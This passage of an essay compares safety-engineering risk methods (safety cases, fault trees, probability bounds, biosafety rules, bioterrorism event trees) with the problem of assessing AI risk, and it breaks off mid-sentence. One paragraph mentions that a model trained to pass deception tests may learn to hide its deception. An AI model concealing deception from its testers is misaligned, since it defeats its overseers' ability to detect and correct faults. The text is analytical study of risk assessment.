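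Engineers can turn a limit on how often an accident may happen into a requirement for a particular safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous surge in pressure occurs at a chemical plant once a year, and that the regulator will tolerate one burst tank in 5,000 years. The relief valve may then fail in no more than one surge in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent. Safety standards group such figures into four "safety integrity levels", and this one falls in level 3, which runs from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Nobody can do the same calculation for a promise that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", a phrase Khlaaf and West criticize in an AI company's framework. The promise contains no number, and the company doesn't define "catastrophe".

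Khlaaf and West focus mainly on military AI. They argue that talk of an arms race with China has made it easier to field systems that would fail established military standards. They want legislators, judges and civil society to agree on how much risk, including how many deaths, society would accept.

Some of their paper is outdated. It dismisses many dangerous capabilities as speculative and says that neural networks can't solve tasks unlike those in their training data. But its argument about who should set the limit doesn't depend on AI being weak, and is stronger if AI is dangerous, because outsiders then have more to lose.

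### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with reasoning and evidence. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. AI researchers have taken a strong interest in them since 2024, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced them.

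Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set a target for the model's safeguards. Engineers set the target first and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. If a company derives the target from its own safety case, the safety case can hardly fail to show that the target is met.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticizes the timing of AI safety cases. Most of these cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests haven't found dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one piece of the evidence. The researchers want an AI safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. It would cover, for instance, whether the developer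 changed the training to limit what the model knows about weapons. They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

The York researchers' own sample case would not satisfy Khlaaf and West, though. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, but the claim doesn't limit the system to one use or give a number for acceptable risk. The case also treats a model's ability to help with weapons as a hazard, whereas Khlaaf and West say that such general capabilities are not hazards in the engineering sense. The York researchers acknowledge that AI has no settled industry standards from which to derive safety requirements. Developers who wanted to meet the assurance field's standards would therefore first have to decide whose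 version to follow.

Leveson's objection applies even to a safety case that follows all the rules. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks that setting out to prove a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because people will look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find accordingly. She says such evidence is always available, whether or not the system is safe.

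The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, the aircraft's long safety case, produced only a year or two earlier, missed obvious risks and concluded that the aircraft was safe. The design flaws behind the fire were about 30 years old. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

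Leveson prefers requiring companies to follow a set process of hazard analysis. On a mailing list for safety engineers, another engineer objected that companies can select their facts under any system of regulation. Leveson (2014) replied that a company following a required process doesn't have to select what it shows the regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate British offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, accepts the danger of bias but considers a strong regulator the remedy, because its staff challenge the company's argument. He also disputes Leveson's claim that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and says the published data don't support it.

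Khlaaf and West believe that engineers have already dealt with confirmation bias by using "defeaters", stated reasons why a claim might be false. If a developer claims that a filter blocks dangerous requests, a defeater might be that the testers wrote only in English. The developer would then have to test other languages or weaken the claim. This works only if someone looks hard for defeaters, and the people who write a safety case may not want to find them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who call confirmation bias a credible criticism, note that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost.

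Wilkinson's remedy is hard to apply to AI now. Offshore operators have to convince a regulator with its own specialists, but in some early AI audits the developer chose and paid the assessor. A safety case written under those conditions deserves less trust than an equally well-argued one from an offshore operator.

### Models without a single use

Defenders of current practice can reply that a general-purpose model has no single use to bound, and that its developer can't assess every use in advance. This reply is strongest for deliberate misuse. Terrorists won't keep to the uses the developer intended, so the worst scenarios fall outside any description of proper operating conditions. General tests of what a model can do are relevant evidence about those scenarios, although Khlaaf and West consider such tests a weak substitute for proper evaluation.

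The reply is much weaker for ordinary deployments. A hospital that installs a model to summarize patient records has a defined use, and it can carry out Khlaaf's assessment even if the developer can't. Khlaaf also rejects the idea that anyone must first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. Developers can limit who may use a model and whether it can reach the internet, among other things, and then assess it within those limits. But a developer can no longer enforce these limits once it has published the model for anyone to download.

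Defenders can also say that people have to make decisions before a complete method exists. Khlaaf and West concede that a society may need years or decades to agree on acceptable risk, while companies release new models every few months. Nuclear history supports this point, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals date from 1983, more than twenty years after the first American commercial reactors started up. But it also shows that officials can make decisions without a complete method. Teller's committee treated ignorance as a reason for caution and proposed keeping people miles from reactors. AI companies could similarly restrict access to a model whose risks they can't yet estimate, and they could keep testing models without calling the results a safety case.

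## The case that AI breaks the assumptions behind older methods

A developer could answer many of the safety engineers' complaints by defining what its model is for, letting outsiders set the limit on risk, and starting its safety case earlier. Some researchers argue that these changes would not be enough, because the older methods rest on assumptions that are false for advanced AI. Of the many differences between AI and earlier technology, only those that would break an assumption behind a method matter to a risk analyst.

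| Claimed difference | Assumption it would break |
|---|---|
| The worst failures have never happened | Analysts can find a base rate, if not for the accident then for its parts |
| Developers train a model's behaviour and don't design it part by part | Engineers can list the components and the ways each one fails |
| People use one model for almost anything | Assessors can write a bounded list of hazards |
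| Abilities change within months | An assessment stays valid until the next scheduled one |
| The harm falls on people outside the operator's control | A company can manage the risk as its own |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists such differences in an appendix to its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The appendix has 14 entries, which NIST calls "new or increased" compared with the risks of ordinary software. Most describe differences of degree rather than kind. For example, AI systems may need more frequent maintenance, and it is harder to predict how they will fail. A few entries are absolute, such as the inability to predict or detect an AI system's side effects beyond statistical measures. The list may change, since NIST says in *Framing Risk*, an online extract from the framework, that a revision is in progress.

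Others think the novelty is overstated. At a NIST workshop, Victoria Pillitteri described AI systems as "fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's brief *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this at much greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects but took decades to spread.

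### Probabilities without a record

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) is by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. It is part of a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. Safety engineers in industry usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of the plant. The engineer writes that AI developers instead "have benchmarks", which are standard tests of what a model can do.

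Analysts can estimate the risk of an accident without a record of similar accidents if they have data on the failures that could lead to it, or a reliable theory. The argument for novelty is that in AI they have neither. Rasmussen's team had no record of meltdowns, but it had failure rates for individual components. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had even less data. Some of them worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. Arthur Compton decided in advance that he would leave the project if the answer was higher than three in a million.

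Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, but they too reject the usual way of estimating its risks. They say a probability is well founded if it comes from a reference class, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. For AI risk they find neither a useful reference class nor a precise model, so the published figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They doubt that anyone can accurately assess AI's risks before deployment, and they prefer to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

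In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks the contrast between AI and older fields is exaggerated. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large trials to cite. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that risk managers have always worked with contested numbers drawn from expert judgement, so AI differs only in degree. He admits that the comparison is imperfect because the engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet designed the future systems that most worry AI researchers.

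Price is right about most cases of misuse. In a scenario where terrorists use a chatbot, many of the steps involve no AI. Analysts can study how many groups want the weapon and how hard it is to buy the equipment, much as they did before. They lack a record mainly for the steps that the chatbot changes. But in a scenario about AI far more capable than people, the steps that decide the outcome depend on how the AI would behave. As the MIRI engineer remarks, nobody can look up what happened in nine of the last ten cases of building such a system. This scenario differs in kind, because analysts have no comparable steps to count and no tested theory to use instead.

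Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI, also say that assessors can't rely on precedent for some dangers. Models can develop behaviour that nobody wrote into them, and assessors can't recognize a danger from past patterns if nothing like it has happened before. The harms that testers can already reproduce, such as deepfakes and help with some cyberattacks, show only the minimum that models can do. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that the lack of precedent calls for more formal analysis, because assessors have to use theory and expert testimony in place of data. They accept that assessors may give inconsistent estimates for scenarios without precedent and may miss dangers that nobody has imagined.

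Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same premise as Wisakanto and colleagues, but they give up on probabilities while Wisakanto and colleagues calculate them. The disagreement is partly about what the numbers are for. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using them in cost-benefit calculations to justify restrictions on AI. Using rough probability bands to decide which of fifty scenarios a developer should investigate first is much less demanding.

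### Behaviour without a parts list

The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The tool had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it. The test data included this information, but a hospital that needed a warning wouldn't have it yet. No part of the tool had broken, and such errors are hard to find in a complex model with many variables.

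Analysing a machine part by part also assumes that engineers can repair one part without disturbing the others. A refinery can replace a faulty valve and keep its failure figures for the pumps. NIST warns that changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter how an AI system performs. A developer that retrains a model to remove one fault can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

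Even the policy experts who wanted NIST to update its existing frameworks found a gap in the older methods. Cybersecurity analysts catalogue each flaw and rate its severity so that software companies and users can patch it. But Stanford HAI explains that a machine-learning model's weakness can lie in how it learned its task, and that hackers who work out the basic model can trick it with slightly distorted data. There may then be no separate fault to patch. The experts presumed that AI risks extend older ones until someone proves otherwise, and in this case the evidence against that presumption is fairly good.

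However, engineers have long experience with one component that nobody designed, the human operator. Reactor analysts don't know what goes on in an operator's brain, but they can estimate how often operators make a given mistake and put the figure in a fault tree. A developer could treat a model the same way. The comparison is weaker where a plant relies on a second person to check the first, because two copies of a model, unlike two operators, will tend to make the same mistake. A model's error rate can also change overnight when a company installs a new version, which has no equivalent in human operators.

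The MIRI engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Nobody repairs a hidden failure until they need the part in an emergency. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to conceal the deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. A refinery's valves can also fail unnoticed, but inspecting them doesn't make their faults harder to detect.

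The old analysis of components fails inside the model, where AI differs in kind from earlier systems. But engineers still design the filters, access rights and shut-off switches around the model in the ordinary way, and can include each of them in a fault tree. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several borrowed safeguards that work even if nobody understands the model. One is the circuit breaker, which stops a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Another is the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the access it needs.

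### One model, countless uses

The MIRI engineer explains that assessors in oil and gas still limit themselves to credible scenarios. Reactor regulators once did much the same with their list of accidents. The scenarios for a general-purpose model have no such obvious limit. NIST lists difficulty in deciding what to test among the risks that AI creates or increases. It also says that earlier guidance doesn't fully cover "off-label" use, such as adapting a system trained in one field for another.

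In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), he answers that AI is abnormal even among general-purpose technologies, because some of its risks emerge from abilities its developers didn't know about.

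AI is not the only technology to have had unforeseen effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that cars and social media also affected society in ways that nobody could have worked out from the technology. They expect the same of AI, and note that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They think it was easier to predict what AI systems would be able to do than what people would do with them.

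Computers also have countless uses, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing. The danger comes from how an attacker combines harmless steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in mail filters, browsers and staff training. This makes the assessor's job easier, because a bank's list of the ways criminals could get into its accounts is long but finite, and most of it predates AI.

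Their history of computing also suggests that generality is a matter of degree. They describe a ladder on which each step reduces the effort a programmer needs to make a computer do something new. But a large enough reduction can remove the stage at which people used to assess the risks. When a company had to commission a program for each new task, somebody had an occasion to ask what could go wrong, and that occasion disappears when an employee can type a request into a chatbot instead. Most of the trouble is with uses like this one, which no organization has chosen or described.

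### Abilities that spread within months

Assessors in industry typically state a risk per year, which helps keep their estimates consistent. This convention works well if the plant changes little over the year.

The AI capabilities available to attackers can change within months. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced capabilities are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, because leading developers sell wide access to their models and other developers publish models that anyone can download. An assessor who ruled out a scenario in spring because criminals couldn't get a capable enough model might have to reconsider it before the end of the year.

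Rapid change can make a yearly risk estimate too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 0.25 per cent in the first quarter. An assessor who expects that rate to continue will put the risk for the year at about 1 per cent. If the chance doubles every quarter, the risk for the year is about 3.7 per cent. This nearly fourfold error is serious, but no larger than the uncertainty assessors already accept when they sort AI scenarios into broad bands. They can reduce the error by repeating the assessment each quarter or with each new model. NIST doesn't treat pace as a difference between AI and ordinary software, since it says that ordinary software is also subject to rapid innovation.

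Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate reason for not worrying much about how fast models improve. They argue that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, which organizations do slowly. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

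Slow adoption is a good reason to expect accidents in hospitals or power stations to build up gradually, but a poor reason to expect the same of attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply to Thompson that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They say that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human can match, and that defenders ended up ahead because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. They also recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. A six-month-old assessment is therefore more likely to mislead a hospital about hackers than about its own use of AI.

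Even monthly assessments would fail if a model could change substantially while assessors were still testing the previous version. Change that fast would make AI different in kind from earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework is correct until some discontinuity occurs, and gives the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. The previous September, he and Kapoor had dismissed this as a route to superintelligence, arguing that better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. By November 2026 they were founding a research organization to gather evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other questions (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*).

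### Harm beyond the company

The case for novelty is weakest where AI harms people who have nothing to do with the company. NIST says ordinary software can also cause harm that extends beyond one enterprise to society. Murray's precedent was environmental assessment, and the Rasmussen study was mostly about risks to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor add the examples of steamboats, mines and meatpacking. Companies in those industries neglected safety because other people bore the costs of accidents, until regulators shifted those costs to the companies.

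They also argue that regulation may fail when harm is hard to attribute to a product. After a plane or car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has caused, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble transport in this respect, and others will resemble social media. A company's risk managers may never learn about harm that is hard to attribute, so counting their own incidents won't give them a base rate for it.

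The size of the possible harm is the best reason for treating AI separately. According to the MIRI engineer, a well-run refinery routinely accepts, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. It would not accept the same chance of poisoning a nearby city. Price observes that the Challenger accident killed seven people, while a catastrophe with advanced AI might kill eight billion. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. Regulators improved the rules for steamboats after some exploded, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Even so, the Manhattan Project and the physicists who built large particle colliders faced this problem before AI developers did.

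### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used colliders to examine what a very low estimate of risk is worth. Some people had feared that a collider might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and safety reports had put the chance close to zero. Ord and colleagues point out that such a report gives the probability of disaster on the condition that its own argument is sound. The reader wants to know the probability of disaster, full stop. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

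P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, disaster remains unlikely, and the reader puts that chance at one in a thousand as well. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

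The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

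A particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on Earth having survived natural particle collisions. But anyone making it must live on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if such collisions had destroyed most planets. The corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument weakens the reassurance it gives without showing that the danger is real.

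An unreliable argument can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues also allow for being wrong themselves. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the risk in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

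The paper doesn't discuss AI, and its formula applies equally to the Rasmussen study's one in five billion. AI differs in the numbers that go into the formula. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer calculates a one-in-a-billion risk from a new model, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is then about one in 1,000. It would be the same if the developer had calculated one in a trillion, so refining the calculation further wouldn't help. But if the developer had calculated a risk of 1 per cent, the possibility of a flaw would leave the estimate unchanged. Doubts about the method therefore matter most when the calculated risk is very low, which is the kind of estimate a developer would most like to publish.

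Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole it made would quickly evaporate. One that didn't would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones, which the Earth has survived. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars still ruled out a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly. AI developers can also offer several arguments, for example that a model is too weak to help a terrorist and that its safeguards would block the attempt. If each argument has a one in ten chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same tests, one fault in those tests could undermine both.

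### The burden of proof

Price argues from the same asymmetry that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk must prove more than those who take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it does far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Criminal courts also divide the burden of proof unequally, though there it falls on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

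Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want restrictions must justify them, because a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They also argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands could increase the danger, because defenders would lose useful tools and many services would share the same weaknesses. If they are right, restrictions can reduce safety as well as cost money, and Price's rule isn't enough to determine which policy is the cautious one.

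Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing where they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until astronomers resolved the question by measuring its path more carefully. No comparable measurement exists for misalignment, and until one does, the possibility that the true risk is zero doesn't mean the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more research to reduce the uncertainty.

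The MIRI engineer shows that a poor estimate can sometimes support a firm conclusion. The engineer takes the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and places it on an enlarged version of a refinery's risk matrix. The estimate is based on opinions, and it covers the whole field of AI over an unstated period, not one project in one year. Yet the true risk would be below Compton's limit of three in a million only if the experts had overestimated it by a factor of more than 10,000.

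Grotto's presumption that AI risks extend older ones is compatible with Price's rule. Grotto and his co-authors were proposing where an assessor should begin, and a wrong starting point only wastes some work as long as someone looks for the gaps. Price was concerned with when people may stop worrying. An assessor can begin with an event tree from the nuclear industry and still refuse to accept a result of one in a billion from it until the developer has shown that the tree's assumptions hold for the AI model.

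## What gene splicing, bioterrorism and COVID-19 show about old frameworks

An assessor can start by presuming that a new risk extends older ones, but still has to work out which of the older knowledge applies. Biologists, security analysts and health planners had to do this for genetically modified bacteria, bioterrorism and pandemics, each time before a disaster had made the answer clear.

### Gene splicing and the bacteriologists

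In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to move genes between species. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, joins in a piece of DNA from another organism and returns the plasmid to a bacterium, which copies the plasmid whenever it divides. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) notes that the added DNA is usually one gene or less, compared with the thousands of genes the bacterium already has.

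Gene-splicing experiments usually used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object because he feared the virus might cause cancer in people. Berg put off the experiment, but the technique soon became much easier and the worry spread. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of work: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they didn't already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Everyone complied, as far as Grace (2015) could establish in *The Asilomar Conference*.

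In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Berg had drawn up the invitation list. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the participants as the elite of their field, but many in the field had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous germs. During one session Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked a panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The panel members admitted that they probably had too little.

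Anderson and a colleague also presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel's report covered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on it. Some of the relevant knowledge had reached the conference, but it had little effect because most participants worked in other fields and had three and a half days to reach agreement.

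The conference agreed, with four or five people voting against, that most experiments could go ahead under safeguards. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Fredrickson then directed, issued rules for the research it funded. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists could reach into only through gloves. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory.

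In January 1977 Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard Medical School, argued that much of what people needed to know to judge the risks of gene splicing could already be found in epidemiology and the study of evolution. In a public lecture that The Harvard Crimson printed in condensed form, he said that both subjects had been "grossly underrepresented" in the discussion, among professionals as well as the public. He called his own credentials modest because he had moved away from medical microbiology years before.

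Davis split the danger into three steps, much as a risk analyst would. An experiment would have to produce a harmful organism, which would have to infect someone in the laboratory and then spread. On the first step, he pointed out that gut bacteria have lived for millions of years among DNA fragments from their hosts' dying cells. Biologists don't find stretches of mammal DNA in *E. coli*, as they would if bacteria gained much from picking up mammal genes.

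For the second step, Davis imagined the worst case, an *E. coli* strain that produced something like botulinum toxin. A worker would have to swallow it, which simple precautions make unlikely. The K-12 strain had also adapted to laboratory life and survived badly in people. In English tests it disappeared within days, even after a dose much larger than an accident would involve. Foreign DNA usually makes a bacterium less fit, and the rules required an even weaker strain for work with mammal DNA. Davis treated these as four low probabilities to multiply, but three of them concern how badly the bacterium survives, so they may not be independent. Grace reports that the weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

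The third step was the most important to Davis, and his evidence for it didn't depend on the bacteria being weak. In 25 years of work on the most contagious and deadly germs known, the US Army's laboratory at Camp Detrick had recorded 423 infections among its staff, none of which spread to anyone outside. The federal Communicable Disease Center had recorded 150 infections, one of which spread to a relative. Like the early reactors' clean record, Detrick's doesn't rule out the danger of spread, since even with a 0.7 per cent chance of spread per infection, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 423 infections. But a gut bacterium should spread less easily than Detrick's germs, because modern sanitation controls intestinal infections much better than respiratory ones.

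That June, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought in specialists on gut bacteria and infectious disease. Talbot reports that they agreed K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA can't turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson notes that they reached this view by deductions similar to those in the Asilomar panel's report, so the main change since 1975 was who examined the evidence. Some early advocates of caution changed their minds. In 1974, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for looser rules.

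The NIH issued revised rules in December 1978, after two rounds of published proposals and a public hearing. The new rules lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. They also included a procedure for further changes, and over the next few years the NIH amended them about every three months. The advisory committee grew from its original 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health.

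Critics said that the experts stood to benefit from a finding that gene-splicing experiments were safe. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), written for Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, observed that most of the scientists on the panel that wrote the first rules were using the technique or planning to, and that some of the panel's advisers had commercial interests in it.

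In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents who had no such stake, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and let the research go ahead. Talbot says that it added a few restrictions to the NIH rules, while Park and Thacher call its requirements significantly stricter. Sheldon Krimsky, a member, wrote that many assurances of safety had rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and thin data. That fairly describes Davis's lecture, but later experience supported Davis. By 1983 researchers had made millions of these DNA combinations in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

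The pause was not necessarily a mistake. Grace finds that scientists in 1975 had no clear reference class for the risk, and that scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better. The caution also did limited harm, because the rules eased within four years. The episode supports borrowing older knowledge, but the useful knowledge was facts about a particular organism, and formal risk analysis played little part.

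AI developers would find it hard to repeat the Falmouth result, because no AI model has a history comparable to K-12's. Scientists had cultured K-12 from a patient in the 1920s, it had stayed stable for half a century, and researchers could feed it to people to see what happened. Grace judges recombinant DNA less novel than AI for a different reason: both the feared harm (disease) and the remedies (such as gloves and quarantine) were familiar.

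### Terrorists in an event tree

Terrorists may change their plans in response to better defences, which bacteria in a laboratory can't do. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) encountered this problem when it applied event trees to bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive required an assessment of biological threats every two years, and DHS completed its first in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by risk to help officials see where American defences were weak and where to spend more.

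The assessment modeled an attack as a tree of up to 18 stages. The next event depended on chance at some stages and on a decision by the terrorists at others. For the terrorists' decisions, DHS used probabilities from intelligence analysts, and it treated both kinds of stage the same way.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its final report, published in September 2008, the council said that treating terrorists' decisions purely as random variables was a fundamental problem. Random variables suit natural disasters, but terrorists observe the defences and choose what to do. The probability that they choose a particular attack should therefore be an output of the analysis, not an input. The council's committee unanimously concluded that DHS needed a better assessment and recommended that nobody base decisions on the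 existing one until DHS had fixed its deficiencies.

A small example with invented numbers shows the flaw. Suppose terrorists can carry out attack A, which would do 100 units of damage, or attack B, which would do 90. Experts think that they will choose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The expected damage from an attack is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 90 = 99

The government then buys a defence, such as a vaccine, that cuts the damage from A to 20. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected damage becomes

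0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27

The defence reduces the damage by only 10 per cent, although it seems to remove almost three-quarters of the risk. Terrorists who can see the defence and want to do as much damage as possible will switch to B, so they will do 90 units of damage instead of 100.

The error can also lead the government to buy the wrong defence. Suppose that for the same money it could cut the damage from both attacks to 60.

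| Choice | Expected damage with fixed probabilities | Damage if terrorists choose the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 99 | 100 |
| Cut A to 20 | 27 | 90 |
| Cut both A and B to 60 | 60 | 60 |

The fixed model favours the defence against A alone, but the broader defence is better if the terrorists are free to choose.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes how terrorists exploited weak points in airport security to bomb Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. They checked in a bag containing the bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. Airline staff transferred it at Frankfurt and again at London, but nobody at either airport inspected it because they assumed someone had done so in Malta. An analyst who studied only London's security would have missed this route.

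The committee found other faults. DHS had asked experts to give a range of probabilities for each event, although only the average affected the result. If an expert thinks the probability of an event could equally well be 10 or 30 per cent, the calculation needs only the average, 20 per cent. The model of how disease spreads needed data that did not exist for some pathogens. DHS also reported relative scores without saying what they were relative to, so officials could see that one agent ranked above another but not how large either risk was.

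To replace the fixed probabilities, the committee described three models:

- **A decision tree.** The analyst keeps most of the event tree but changes each terrorist decision from a chance event into a choice of whichever branch does the most expected damage. DHS could have built this fairly quickly with standard software.
- **A three-stage optimization.** The government first chooses its defences, the terrorists see them and choose an attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. If *d* is a set of defences, *a* an attack and *m* an effort to limit the damage, the model looks for

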